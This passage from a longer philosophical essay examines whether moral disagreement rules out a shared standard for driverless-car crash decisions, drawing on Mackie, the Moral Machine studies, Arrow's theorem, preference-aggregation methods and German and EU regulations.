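Disagreement rules out unanimity and makes full convergence unlikely, but the other three kinds of agreement are still possible, and ordinary traffic law seems to work with those. Defending premise 3 requires explaining why a driverless car needs more complete agreement than a speed limit, which also trades lives against other things. One reason may be that a speed limit doesn't pick out a victim, whereas a rule for the brake-failure case assigns the death to the passenger. That is a good reason to restrict what a majority may impose on a minority, but it doesn't show that everyone has to agree.

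### The argument that there is no right answer

A more radical worry is that there may be nothing to agree on. If careful people keep disagreeing about who should die, perhaps no answer is correct. The best-known argument of this type comes from the philosopher John Mackie, who used it in 1977 to support his view that there are no moral facts. Set out in steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Moral codes differ between societies, between periods, and between groups within one society.
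2. These differences could have arisen because objective values exist and most people perceive them badly. They could also have arisen because people's moral codes reflect the way they live.
3. The second explanation is better. People approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, and not the other way round.
4. So the differences count against the existence of objective values.

Mackie knew that scientists disagree too, but he attributed their disputes to inadequate evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory*, he also wanted to explain why moral disputes are unusually hard to resolve. The Moral Machine data contain the kind of pattern he had in mind. Visitors from more unequal countries had a stronger preference for sparing people of higher status. It is more plausible that inequality shaped their views than that they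 had perceived that higher-status people are worth more.

The trouble is in step 4, because the way-of-life explanation is compatible with moral facts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) points out. People could absorb their views from their surroundings, and some of those views could still be true. The argument needs a further premise, such as that if there were moral facts, people would come to agree on them under favourable conditions. It would then need evidence of disagreement that would survive full information, clear thinking and freedom from bias, which is much harder to show.

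Moral realists, who believe in objective moral facts, have several explanations for ordinary disagreement. People who argue about the death penalty often disagree about its effects, and people who argue about swerving may disagree about whether a swerve would work. Self-interest also distorts judgement, as it did when participants in a study by Mayer and colleagues played passengers or pedestrians. Some disagreements may be only apparent. People in two countries may agree that pedestrians should take reasonable care, yet one country may excuse crossing against the signal because it has few safe crossings, while the other condemns it.

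Realists can also admit that some moral questions are too vague to have an exact answer. There may be no fact about how many pensioners' lives equal one child's, even if it is a fact that cars shouldn't target minorities. Critics find this less convincing for the fiercest disputes, because competent people would probably notice if a question had no exact answer and withhold judgement. Instead, many of them hold firm, opposing views.

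The philosophers John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich think they have a plausible example of a disagreement that would survive ideal conditions. Certain kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North, and the researchers they cite traced this difference to a "culture of honor", which permits harsh responses to small insults. Many early settlers in the South came from herding societies, where a reputation for violent retaliation protected a family's cattle. Neither Southerners nor Northerners seem to have obvious facts wrong. But the evidence doesn't show that their disagreement would outlast systematic reflection, and the three philosophers present their conclusion as tentative.

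Enoch, in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism*, concludes that some arguments from disagreement clearly fail and that others challenge realism without refuting it. Mackie's argument seems to be one of the challenges. Disagreement alone can't show that no answer is correct. Some people think the Earth is four thousand years old, but their disagreement with others doesn't show that it has no age.

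### Why a regulator can't wait for the philosophers

If moral realism is true, the brake-failure case may have a correct answer, but the regulator still has to find it. Being right about morality also doesn't give anyone the authority to make rules for other people, and citizens who reject the answer still have to share the road with the cars.

If Mackie is right that all moral claims are mistaken, somebody still has to decide what the car does. The regulator couldn't conclude that she ought to follow the majority or let every carmaker choose, because those are moral claims too.

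Rawls wanted political philosophy to stay out of the dispute over whether values are objective. He saw no prospect of political agreement on it, so he looked for standards that each citizen could accept as true, or at least as reasonable, from within their own outlook. He called this applying the principle of toleration to philosophy itself.

Metaethics still has some bearing on policy. Relativists think that the truth of a moral judgement depends on the beliefs or practices of some group, and Paulo and colleagues suggest that this view fits more easily with giving weight to public preferences. Even so, a relativist regulator would have to decide whether to count the beliefs of the whole country, the city, or the people who use the crossing. Another argument from disagreement concludes, more modestly, that people should be less sure of a view that equally capable people reject. A regulator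 who accepted this argument would have a reason to choose rules that she could easily revise.

### What authority public opinion has

The philosopher John Harris thinks it would be outrageous to let people's preferences decide who lives and dies. In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), he reconstructs the reasoning behind the Moral Machine in four steps. Researchers first find out what the public prefers. They then present cars programmed to follow those preferences as having the best solutions. Next, they assume that public agreement makes it morally permissible to act on the preferences. Finally, they infer that the cars may kill people outside to save the people inside. Harris thinks the argument fails at every step.

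Paulo and colleagues quote Harris's comparison with people who settle whether the world is flat by asking which answer everyone would prefer. The comparison holds only if moral questions resemble questions about the Earth's shape, which Mackie would have denied. But Harris's objection doesn't depend on the comparison, because a majority can also be prejudiced. Savulescu and colleagues mention smaller trolley studies in which many people put compatriots before foreigners, and some discriminated by race, social class or disability. They argue that policymakers should ignore a preference for saving one's own ethnic group, however strong it is.

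A majority can also vote in its own interest. Paulo and colleagues imagine a population that is 70% elderly voting on whether cars should spare the old or the young. The philosopher Hubert Etienne objects instead that the site's visitors gave their first reactions without reasoning about them. He argues that "aggregating individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge" (summarised in Rigley, 2022, *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*).

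Harris also cites an English case of 1884, in which two shipwrecked sailors were charged with murder for killing and eating their cabin boy, although they had acted to save their own lives and a third man's. Harris concludes that necessity doesn't excuse killing an innocent person, whatever the public may prefer. Paulo and colleagues reply that the sailors were individuals in an emergency, whereas a legislature would make a general rule for crashes it knows will happen. Legislatures can also change the law, and often do because the public wants it.

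Harris's reconstruction is too harsh on the Moral Machine researchers. They advised policymakers to be aware of public preferences, and Bonnefon has since explained that they never meant to decide by poll what cars should do. He regretted that the specialists who advised the German government on driverless cars hadn't asked citizens for their preferences, especially where the specialists disagreed.

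Savulescu and colleagues add a democratic argument to the familiar one that people won't use cars whose rules they dislike. They argue that if the public wants a policy, that is a reason for the government to choose it, though other reasons can outweigh it.

Leaving the public out wouldn't remove intuition from the decision. Moral theories conflict, and most philosophers rely on their own intuitions to defend them. Research has found that philosophers' verdicts also shift with the order and wording of the cases. A regulator who relied only on experts could therefore replace the prejudices of the majority with those of a few unusual people, or pick the experts who already agreed with her.

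Harris's work shows how hard it would be to rely on a single expert. *Collective reflective equilibrium, algorithmic bioethics and complex ethics* credits him with both the "fair innings" argument, which sets a full life at about 70 or 80 years, and the egalitarian argument that everyone has an equal claim to the longest and best life they can have. The first argument would favour a 30-year-old over an 85-year-old, but the second apparently wouldn't.

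### Testing opinions before using them

Paulo and colleagues defend the use of well-designed surveys in making law. But when a majority would sacrifice a minority for dubious reasons, they write, "we need to be able to dismiss their preferences somehow". Savulescu and colleagues propose a way to do this, called collective reflective equilibrium in practice.

The first stage is to screen the survey data. The respondents should represent the population, understand the question and have time to think. Their answers should not depend on irrelevant changes in wording and should match how people behave, as far as anyone can tell. Savulescu and colleagues give a medical example in which fewer than 45% of pregnant women surveyed said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do so.

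In the second stage, a group that may include policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, scientists and lay people compares the surviving preferences with the main moral theories. The group drops any preference that most reasonable theories reject, however popular. A preference that fits several theories has a strong claim to shape policy. The result then goes into the ordinary democratic process. Public opinion matters most where the theories reasonably disagree.

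Savulescu and colleagues tried this on three preferences from the Moral Machine and one from other research, a preference for saving people without disabilities.

| Preference | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Kantian | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people over fewer | For | For | Against | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Women over men | Against | Against | Against | Ignore it |
| Younger over older | For | For, at least if the age gap is large | Against | Deliberate further, perhaps count only large gaps |
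| Non-disabled over disabled | Depends on how disability affects wellbeing | Perhaps, if the disability is very severe | Against | Undecided |

The idea of counting only large age gaps comes partly from a study in which participants chose which of two infants to save when intensive care was scarce. They favoured the infant who would live much longer, but tended to toss a coin when the difference was as small as 40 years against 41. In the same study, 107 of 109 participants chose to save five lives over one, and the other two wanted to toss a coin. Bodenschatz and colleagues found far more support for lotteries when a car had to kill either one pedestrian or two, possibly because the difference in the number of lives saved was smaller.

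This method makes it possible to reject a popular prejudice without ignoring the public altogether. But on whether the number of lives should count, the Kantian theory is outnumbered two to one, and a different selection of theories could have changed the result. Savulescu and colleagues defend counting theories by arguing that more people can accept a policy if several theories support it, and they compare this to Rawls's overlapping consensus. They admit that they have no ready way to handle a widespread preference that some theories support and others reject, and the preference for the young is one of these.

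Their screening was also lenient. They were reasonably confident that all nine Moral Machine preferences were genuine, including the one for sparing women, although nearly everyone in Bigman and Gray's surveys wanted cars to ignore sex when given that option. The theories would have eliminated the preference for women anyway, but for age, the choice of survey question could determine whether there is a clear public preference to test.

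Königs (2022) thinks philosophers have found no convincing principle that justifies judging the Switch and Footbridge trolley cases differently. He concludes in *Of trolleys and self-driving cars* that people's reactions to individual crash cases are unreliable, and that anyone working on the ethics of driverless cars should rely instead on more general judgements, such as whether a person's sex matters. On that view, a survey that asks directly whether cars should consider sex is more useful than millions of judgements about pictures of crashes.

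A referendum could put a general question to everybody. In *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu compared referendums with the screening method, using the example of whether patients' responsibility for their own illness should affect their treatment. They found that referendums often give coarse results that don't capture the reasoning behind people's preferences. A yes vote on "Should cars save the greater number?" wouldn't show whether voters had thought about being passengers themselves, or whether they would still vote yes if the greater number were crossing illegally.

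### One standard for the world or one for each country

Anyone who consults the public has to decide which public to consult. Savulescu and colleagues ask whether cars should follow the preferences that are strongest overall or those that are strongest where the car operates. These can differ. Worldwide, the Moral Machine found a stronger preference for sparing the young than for sparing people who obeyed the law, but in its Eastern cluster the preference for sparing the young was the weaker of the two.

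Countries can manage with different traffic rules. British drivers keep left and French drivers keep right, and nobody thinks either side is morally better, but everyone on the same road has to keep to the same side. Rules for life-or-death choices don't need even that much coordination, because a car can swerve into a wall whether or not the next car would have done the same. The case for a worldwide standard therefore has to be a moral one.

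That case is strong for some limits. A car that chose its victims by ethnicity would be wrong in every country, whatever the local majority thought. The case is much weaker for how much weight a car gives its own passengers, since reasonable people disagree about that everywhere. A few worldwide limits with national rules inside them would count as a shared standard and would need far less agreement than a single rule. National rules would also be easier to change, because one parliament can act faster than two hundred governments can renegotiate a treaty. Change may be needed. Paulo and colleagues expect moral preferences to shift once most cars are driverless, so programming that was acceptable in 2023 may no longer be acceptable in 2033.

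If countries set different rules for driverless cars, it seems better for each car to follow the rule of the country it is in, as with speed limits. A human driver who crosses from Britain to France switches sides of the road and watches for new speed limits, but her reflexes stay the same. A driverless car could load a different decision rule at the border. If each car instead kept the rule of the country where it was registered, two cars on the same street might treat the same pedestrian differently. Owners could also register their cars wherever the law favoured passengers, much as shipowners register ships in countries with lax regulations.

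The passenger might object, since she may have bought the car in a country where it would protect her and an hour later be riding in one where it would drive her into a wall. Lin's complaint about sacrificing passengers who didn't know this could happen applies to her unless the car warns her at the border. Carmakers would also have to test their software under every country's rule. But with a method like Geisslinger and colleagues', the rules of two countries might differ only in a few weights.

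## Turning divided opinions into one rule by voting

A parliament that writes its own rule for driverless cars has to choose one while its citizens still disagree, and the obvious way to choose is to vote. Voting is a form of aggregation, which combines many people's differing judgements into one decision by a fixed method. If aggregation works, a country can have a shared standard without everyone agreeing on it, and premise 3 of the argument, that disagreement rules out such a standard, is false. But different aggregation methods can produce different rules from the same opinions.

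### When majorities go in a circle

Suppose three groups of equal size rank three rules. The first rule minimises deaths, the second keeps the car in its lane whatever happens, and the third draws lots among the available paths.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Fewest deaths | Stay in lane | Lottery |
| Group 2 | Stay in lane | Lottery | Fewest deaths |
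| Group 3 | Lottery | Fewest deaths | Stay in lane |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer fewest deaths to staying in lane. Groups 1 and 2 prefer staying in lane to a lottery. Groups 2 and 3 prefer a lottery to fewest deaths. Every rule therefore loses to another by two groups to one, even though each group's ranking is consistent. This is a majority cycle, also called a Condorcet cycle after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it.

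If parliament votes on two of the rules and then puts the winner up against the third, whoever sets the order of the votes decides which rule wins. Starting with fewest deaths against staying in lane leads to the lottery. Starting with staying in lane against the lottery leads to fewest deaths, and starting with the lottery against fewest deaths leads to staying in lane. The Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, doesn't settle the choice either, because all three rules get the same total here.

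Voters' real opinions may not form a cycle. If more than half of voters rank minimizing deaths as their first choice, no other rule can beat it in a head-to-head vote. A cycle also needs at least three options, so one can't occur in a vote on the brake-failure case alone, where the car can only hit the wall or the pedestrians. But a parliament has to choose among many general rules, so a cycle could occur there.

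### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that the problem goes far beyond majority voting. His theorem applies whenever a finite group of two or more voters ranks three or more options. It says that no method of combining their rankings into one collective ranking can meet all four of these conditions:

- The method works for every possible set of individual rankings, and its result is always complete and consistent. (If A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C.)
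- If every voter ranks A above B, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders those two, and not on what anyone thinks of a third option.
- There is no dictator, meaning a voter whose preference between any two options always becomes the collective one.

Majority voting breaks the first condition, as the three groups show, and the Borda count breaks the third. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that can be applied to cars. Suppose a car can take any of five paths. Half of the voters rank them A, B, C, D, E, and the other half rank them D, E, A, B, C. With four points for a first place, three for a second and so on, A beats D by 6 to 5. If a parked lorry then blocks B and C, which the car wasn't going to take anyway, a first place is worth only two points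 and D beats A by 3 to 2.

Hardly anyone would give up the second or fourth condition. The others are more negotiable.

The method doesn't have to cope with every possible set of rankings if opinions have some structure. Suppose the only question is how much a passenger's life should count compared with a pedestrian's, and three equal groups want 1, 1.5 and 3. If each group prefers settings closer to its own ideal, 1.5 beats any lower number with the votes of the second and third groups, and any higher number with the votes of the first and second. The middle position always wins, so there is no cycle. This helps methods like Geisslinger and colleagues', which turn the moral disagreement into a few weights, but it works reliably only when people vote on one weight at a time. Cycles can return if they vote on several together.

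Parliament could also ask how strongly people feel. Arrow's theorem covers only methods that use rankings, so it doesn't apply to a method that adds up strengths of preference. But somebody has to decide how one person's strong feeling compares with another's, and voters have a reason to exaggerate.

A third way to resolve a cycle is to use chance. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called a maximal lottery. It gives each option a probability, chosen so that no other option or mixture of options would beat the lottery on average in head-to-head majority votes. If one option beats all the others, it is certain to be chosen. In the example with three groups, each rule has a one-in-three chance.

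### A voting system built on the Moral Machine

Noothigattu and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on the Moral Machine, built a system that could in principle take such a vote inside a car. They argue that society can automate these decisions without first finding the correct ethical principles. The system would take a vote only if the car could not avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle what it should do. Their method has four steps.

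1. **Collect choices.** They used 18,254,285 forced choices by 1,303,778 Moral Machine visitors, about 14 each. A list of 23 numbers describes each outcome, including how many characters of each type would die, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.

2. **Learn a model of each voter.** The model gives voter $i$ a set of weights $\beta_i$, one for each of the 23 numbers. An outcome's score is the sum of its numbers multiplied by the weights. The probability that the voter prefers outcome $x$ to outcome $z$ is
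$$P_i(x \succ z) = \Phi\big(\beta_i \cdot (x - z)\big)$$
where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. Suppose a voter's weights are −1 for each adult killed and −1.5 for each child. Killing one child scores −1.5 and killing two adults scores −2. The difference is 0.5, so the model expects her to choose the child's death 69% of the time.

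3. **Summarise the models in one.** A car can't consult 1.3 million models in a split second, so the system averages their weights beforehand:
$$\hat\beta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\beta_i$$

4. **Vote on the new dilemma.** The summary model stands for a whole electorate, because it implies how likely each ranking of the available outcomes is. The system could apply a voting rule to those rankings, but it doesn't need to. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the outcome with the highest score $\hat\beta \cdot x$ is always a winner, or tied for first place, under any voting rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support.

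The choice of voting rule doesn't matter in the last result because step 3 has already combined 1.3 million real voters into one average voter. Each outcome now has a single score, so the ranking can't contain a cycle, and any cycle in the real voters' opinions is hidden. Blocking a path the car wouldn't have taken also no longer changes its choice among the rest.

Averaging does have one advantage over the method chatbot developers usually use, which is to fit a single scoring model to everyone's pooled comparisons. Halpern and colleagues explain that if such a model has to calculate scores from a limited set of features, it can rank A below B even when everyone prefers A. Averaging individual weights avoids this problem, because if A scores higher than B in every voter's model, it also scores higher in the average.

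In 3,000 test dilemmas, the summary model picked the same winner as a Borda count over a sample of the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. This agreement shows that step 3 loses little information, but not that the individual models were right about the individuals, which Noothigattu and colleagues had no way to check on the real data. In simulations with invented voters, the method picked the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 choices per voter and 92.4% with 100, whereas the real visitors had made about 14 choices each.

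Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge this shortage and other limits. Visitors may have known little about the dilemmas or answered hastily. Using sex and profession at all is also contentious, and the data don't cover probabilities or degrees of injury. The researchers regard at least some of these limits as faults of a first version. In a related project, a few dozen people involved in a Pittsburgh food charity voted on which organisations should get donated food. Many answered up to 100 questions, and models built from their answers predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

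### Breaking ties between kidney patients

A more cautious design uses public opinion only after a more important goal has been met. In a kidney exchange, patients who are medically incompatible with their willing donors swap donors with one another. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and often several sets tie for the most. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used public judgements to choose among them.

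They first asked 100 people which features of patients an allocation policy morally ought to consider and which it ought not to. Age, health-related behaviour and general health came up most often as acceptable, though the question had mentioned age as an example. Another 289 people then compared eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before their diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or were otherwise healthy. Each participant judged all 28 possible pairs. From the answers, the researchers estimated a score $p$ for each patient with the Bradley-Terry model:

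$$P(i \text{ chosen over } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

The young, healthy, light drinker got a score of 1. A young light drinker with cancer in remission got 0.24, and a young, healthy, heavy drinker got 0.10, so participants penalized heavy drinking more than cancer in remission. The old heavy drinker with cancer got 0.003.

These scores are easy to misread. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, the young patient's score is nine times as high, but that doesn't mean society values the young patient's life nine times as much. Noothigattu and colleagues consider this the main weakness of the approach. Freedman and colleagues limited the scores' influence by using them only to break ties, so they could never reduce the number of transplants. When they replaced the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on), the results hardly changed.

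In simulations of five years of matching, about 62% of patients found a match with or without the scores, but the scores changed which patients those were. With the scores, the algorithm matched the most popular kind of patient nearly twice as often as the least popular, whereas without them it treated all eight kinds about equally. Almost all of the effect was on patients who were hard to match because of their own blood type or their donor's. Freedman and colleagues advise against using their weights in a real exchange, which would need more detailed features and input from patients, donors and surgeons.

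A car could work the same way, comparing expected deaths first and using the public's other preferences only to break ties. That would help when the choice is between one pedestrian and one passenger, but it assumes the number of deaths should come first, which Groups 2 and 3 would dispute.

### Prejudice in, prejudice out

Conitzer and colleagues, whose work Noothigattu and colleagues built on, hoped that combining many people's moral views would cancel out individual mistakes. Combining views can't correct mistakes that most people share, such as the Moral Machine visitors' preference for executives over the homeless, which The Conversation's *What do we want driverless cars to do in unavoidable fatal crashes?* calls troubling. Noothigattu and colleagues describe their system's decisions as arguably "credible", but *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that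 a credible decision isn't necessarily ethical and that the bias would end up in the vehicles.

The simplest reply is to veto some features, so that the car never receives them. Freedman and colleagues did this by popular vote, and most of their participants rejected the use of race, but a constitution can also impose a veto without a vote. Such a veto overrides few people's preferences if most people want cars to ignore sex and status, as surveys that offer a neutral answer suggest. It doesn't remove every bias, because a permitted feature can stand in for a forbidden one. For example, a rule that favours people with good health prospects will favour the rich if the rich are healthier.

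### Answers that change from week to week

An average of preferences is only as reliable as the answers that go into it, and people don't always give the same answer twice. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed people the same pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order of presentation. Participants hardly ever changed their answers when nearly everyone agreed on who should get the kidney, but in controversial cases they departed from their usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found rates of 6% to 20% among 404 people, and the rates were highest in the hardest cases.

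Random slips do less harm than these figures suggest. If 60% of people favour one rule and everyone gives the wrong answer 15% of the time, a survey will find 57% support, which is still a majority. Unlike random slips, changes of mind needn't cancel out. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to rely on fewer factors as the sessions went on, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they were tired. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), some people changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant, such as whether a patient has dependents, while they were explaining their view. Asking people only once doesn't show whether their answers are considered views or first reactions.

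Simple comparisons also don't show how strongly people feel. If a survey asks each person one question and the answers split evenly, the public may be indifferent or divided into two passionate camps. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to distinguish these cases, under fairly mild assumptions. The difference matters for the near-even split between passengers and pedestrians, because an indifferent public would accept either rule, whereas if there are two passionate camps, either rule would leave half the country feeling wronged.

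### Outvoted minorities

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) proved that averaging gives a minority less than its proportional share of disputed cases. Their model has a majority and a minority, each with uniform preferences, and uses the averaging method from Noothigattu and colleagues. The minority's share shrinks as the groups disagree more, which is when it most needs protection. By their geometry, a 30% minority wins about 26% of the disputes if the groups disagree about half of all cases, but only about 13% if they disagree about five cases in six.

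The result is worse if people answer strategically. Suppose the minority wants more protection for passengers and overstates its view. Because the majority is larger, it can always overstate its own view in the other direction until the average is exactly what it wants. Feffer and colleagues showed that whenever the two groups reach a stable outcome, the majority wins every dispute. Moral Machine visitors had no reason to exaggerate because no car was going to follow their answers, but voters might exaggerate if they knew that real cars would.

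Taking the median of each weight instead of the average makes exaggeration pointless in this setting, but the majority then wins every dispute, even when everybody is honest. Another option is to follow the preferences of one citizen picked at random. Nobody gains by lying, and a 30% minority gets its way 30% of the time on average. But few people would want a stranger's views to govern every car in the country until the next draw.

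Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, ask which options a society should permit at all, rather than which one should win, and they let minorities block some of them. In the basic version, a quarter of voters can block an option if they all disapprove of it and all prefer more than three quarters of the other options to it. In a second version, which gives larger groups extra power, a tenth of voters can block about 11% of the options, a third can block half, and any majority can block whatever it disapproves of.

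Dong and colleagues tested these methods on preferences that earlier researchers had estimated for 137 Moral Machine voters. Each of 60 trials used 100 possible policies for driverless cars, and in every trial at least one policy had the approval of all 137 voters. However, nobody had asked the voters which policies they approved of. Dong and colleagues inferred approval from the estimated preferences, for example by counting each voter's highest-ranked policies as approved, so a stricter cut-off could have removed the unanimity.

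The size of a minority's veto also depends on the list of options. If a fifth of the listed policies would target a minority that makes up a tenth of the population, the minority can't block them all by itself. A ban on targeting minorities would exclude all of these policies, however many were listed.

### Asking people who have talked it over

Voters may never have thought about the question before they answer it, and no formula for combining their answers can fix that. A citizens' jury tries to fix it through discussion. It brings together 12 to 24 people who reflect the make-up of an area to spend two to seven days on one clearly framed question, according to *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI* (2022). They usually hear from experts before they discuss it. Juries can produce ideas the organisers hadn't expected, but the framework warns of groupthink,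 framing that prejudges the answer, and samples too small to cover the range of public opinion.

Juries can draw distinctions that a quick survey would miss. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) mentions a British study that asked juries whether it matters more that an automated system is accurate or that its decisions can be explained. The participants put accuracy first in healthcare but not in the other situations they considered. *Trial of an AI* (2019) describes a public mock trial of a driverless car, where the organisers found the audience willing to work through complex problems. They had chosen to focus on responsibility for harm rather than the trolley problem.

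Britain has also tried discussion on driverless cars specifically. Reed Mobility's *Self-driving but guided by people* (2023) came out of workshops and surveys paid for by the Rees Jeffreys Road Fund, a transport research charity. According to the fund, several "ethical red lines" seemed to have broad support. The cars should make roads safer, operate within a clear legal framework, take no risks to save time or money, and protect all road users equally.

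These red lines would rule out a car that always puts its passengers first, but they would not settle the dispute among the three groups, because each could claim that its own rule protects everyone equally. Discussion might still help prevent a cycle. If the groups came to see that they disagree about how much weight to give passengers, they could vote on that weight, and the middle position would win.

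### A fair decision without a consensus

Suppose the three groups draw lots and "stay in lane" comes up. The draw was fair because every rule had the same chance and nobody controlled the agenda. Yet two thirds of the population still prefer "fewest deaths" to "stay in lane", and the draw gives them no reason to change their minds. The groups now share a standard, but they may have agreed only on how to choose it.

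Even an agreement on how to combine votes needs justification, because each method treats minorities differently. Averaging favours the majority, letting a randomly chosen citizen decide gives each minority a chance equal to its share of the population, and vetoes protect minorities from what they dislike most. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats disagreement as irreducible and the choice of a principled method as the main problem. Under Arrow's theorem, every ranking method has some defect, so those who lose a vote can always point to one. They are more likely to accept the result if parliament chose the method before anyone knew which rule it would favour.

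Premise 3 is therefore false if a shared standard only has to be one rule that applies to everyone. A vote can produce such a rule, within limits that protect minorities. But it can't make the people who lose the vote believe that the rule is right, and they will still have to cross the road in front of cars that follow it.

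## What governments have agreed for roads, hospitals and weapons

Germany, the EU, Britain and the UN have written rules that bear on what a driverless car does when it cannot save everyone, without waiting for the public to agree about such cases. If premise 3 were right that disagreement rules out a shared standard, these rules should be either impossible or empty. Some are nearly empty on the central question, but not all.

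### Germany's ethics commission

In 2016 the German transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, set up a commission of 14 experts under Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. Its members included philosophers, lawyers, theologians and engineers, according to TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. The commission started work that September and published 20 rules the following June (Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving, 2017). The cabinet adopted an action plan to implement the results, Traffic Technology Today reported, but the rules themselves were advisory.

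The commission wanted cars to avoid critical situations. If a car can't, it should put human life before animals and property, so it should hit a dog or wreck itself rather than injure a person. Another rule, as summarised by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, makes any distinction by age, gender or physical or mental constitution "impermissible". Most people also want cars to ignore sex and status when surveys include that option, but the public is split on whether cars should ignore age.

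The rules are much less definite about numbers. They prohibit offsetting victims against one another, but allow that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The prohibition echoes a 2006 ruling in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The court held that the state would be treating the innocent passengers as mere objects, even if they were likely to die anyway.

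The second half depends on a difference between the airliner and a car. The air force would know exactly whom it was about to kill, whereas programmers write a car's software before anyone knows who will be at risk. At that point, a rule that lowers everyone's risk equally is in everyone's interest, including that of the person it eventually kills. This condition is hard to meet, though, because people who never walk don't share in the benefit. The commission could not reach a consensus on every point here and recommended further study.

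In the brake-failure case, these rules permit the car to hit the wall and kill its passenger instead of the three pedestrians, but they do not clearly require it. Another rule supports the swerve, because it forbids those who create traffic risks from sacrificing people who have no part in them. The commission also held that nobody can standardise a genuine choice between lives, or program it in a way that is beyond ethical doubt. Christoph Lütge, one of its members, said in the TUM interview that "programmers should not decide who lives and who dies".

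### What the German law kept and dropped

The commission's report helped lead to a German law of July 2021 that allows driverless cars on public roads in approved areas. In its bill (Bundestag *Drucksache 19/27439*), the government argued that without regulation the country would miss an important chance to make its roads safer.

Section 1e of the amended Road Traffic Act requires every such car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm to one thing or another is unavoidable, the system must take into account how important each is, putting human life first. If the car has to endanger one human life or another, the system may not weigh them by personal characteristics.

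The law turned the commission's points of agreement into binding duties. It left out the two points the members had struggled with, the ban on offsetting victims and the remark that reducing the number of injuries may be justifiable. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, a legal article on the act, therefore refers to its "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas and criticizes Germany's ambition to be a model for other countries.

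A lawyer could argue the brake-failure case either way under this law. Hitting the wall reduces harm, because one person dies instead of three. But a court that followed the 2006 ruling might object to a rule that sacrifices one innocent person to save others. The ban on considering personal characteristics doesn't settle the question, because group size and being inside the car aren't personal characteristics in the ordinary sense.

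The law is more specific about routine driving. If a car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop safely and propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who can approve it remotely. This would work for a car stuck behind a slow cyclist on a road with a solid centre line, but in a dilemma case no supervisor could answer in time.

### The EU's rule on passengers and pedestrians

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the tests that a driverless vehicle's software must pass before the vehicle can be sold anywhere in the EU. Its ban on weighting people by personal characteristics is almost a translation of the German clause. It also provides that the protection of human life outside the vehicle "shall not be subordinated" to the protection of human life inside it, a rule that the German law does not contain.

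An EU rule, binding in all 27 member states, forbids carmakers from programming their cars to put passengers first, though Moral Machine visitors were almost evenly split on this question. The Commission adopted the rule after consulting a technical committee on motor vehicles, in an annex that also covers hazard lights and door locks.

The rule stops a manufacturer from ranking pedestrians below passengers, but it doesn't prohibit the reverse. A car that always sacrificed its passenger would comply with the rule, though this would be hard to reconcile with the general duty to minimise risks to "the vehicle occupants and other road users".

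If the brakes are failing, the regulation also requires the car to bring itself to a stop with whatever braking and steering performance it has left, and allows it to brake harder than usual. If that isn't enough to spare the three pedestrians, the duty to minimise risks, by steering if necessary, suggests that it should steer into the wall. But a manufacturer could program its cars never to leave their lane in an emergency. Such a car would kill the pedestrians whoever was inside it, so the manufacturer could argue that it has subordinated nobody. The regulation contains no example that would settle the point.

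Under another clause, the car should take the vulnerability of road users into account. This is easy to reconcile with impartiality when comparing a cyclist with a lorry driver, because the cyclist is vulnerable from having no metal shell. But a frail pensioner is vulnerable because of her age, and taking a personal characteristic into account conflicts with impartiality. Geisslinger and colleagues' method avoids this conflict by ignoring age.

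Approval authorities may find the life-and-death clauses hard to check. A manufacturer has to explain in its application how it arrived at the system's logic, but the official template has no heading for unavoidable harm. If the driving software is a neural network trained on human driving, nobody has specified how much weight to give passengers' safety, but the network may still have learned human drivers' habit of protecting themselves.

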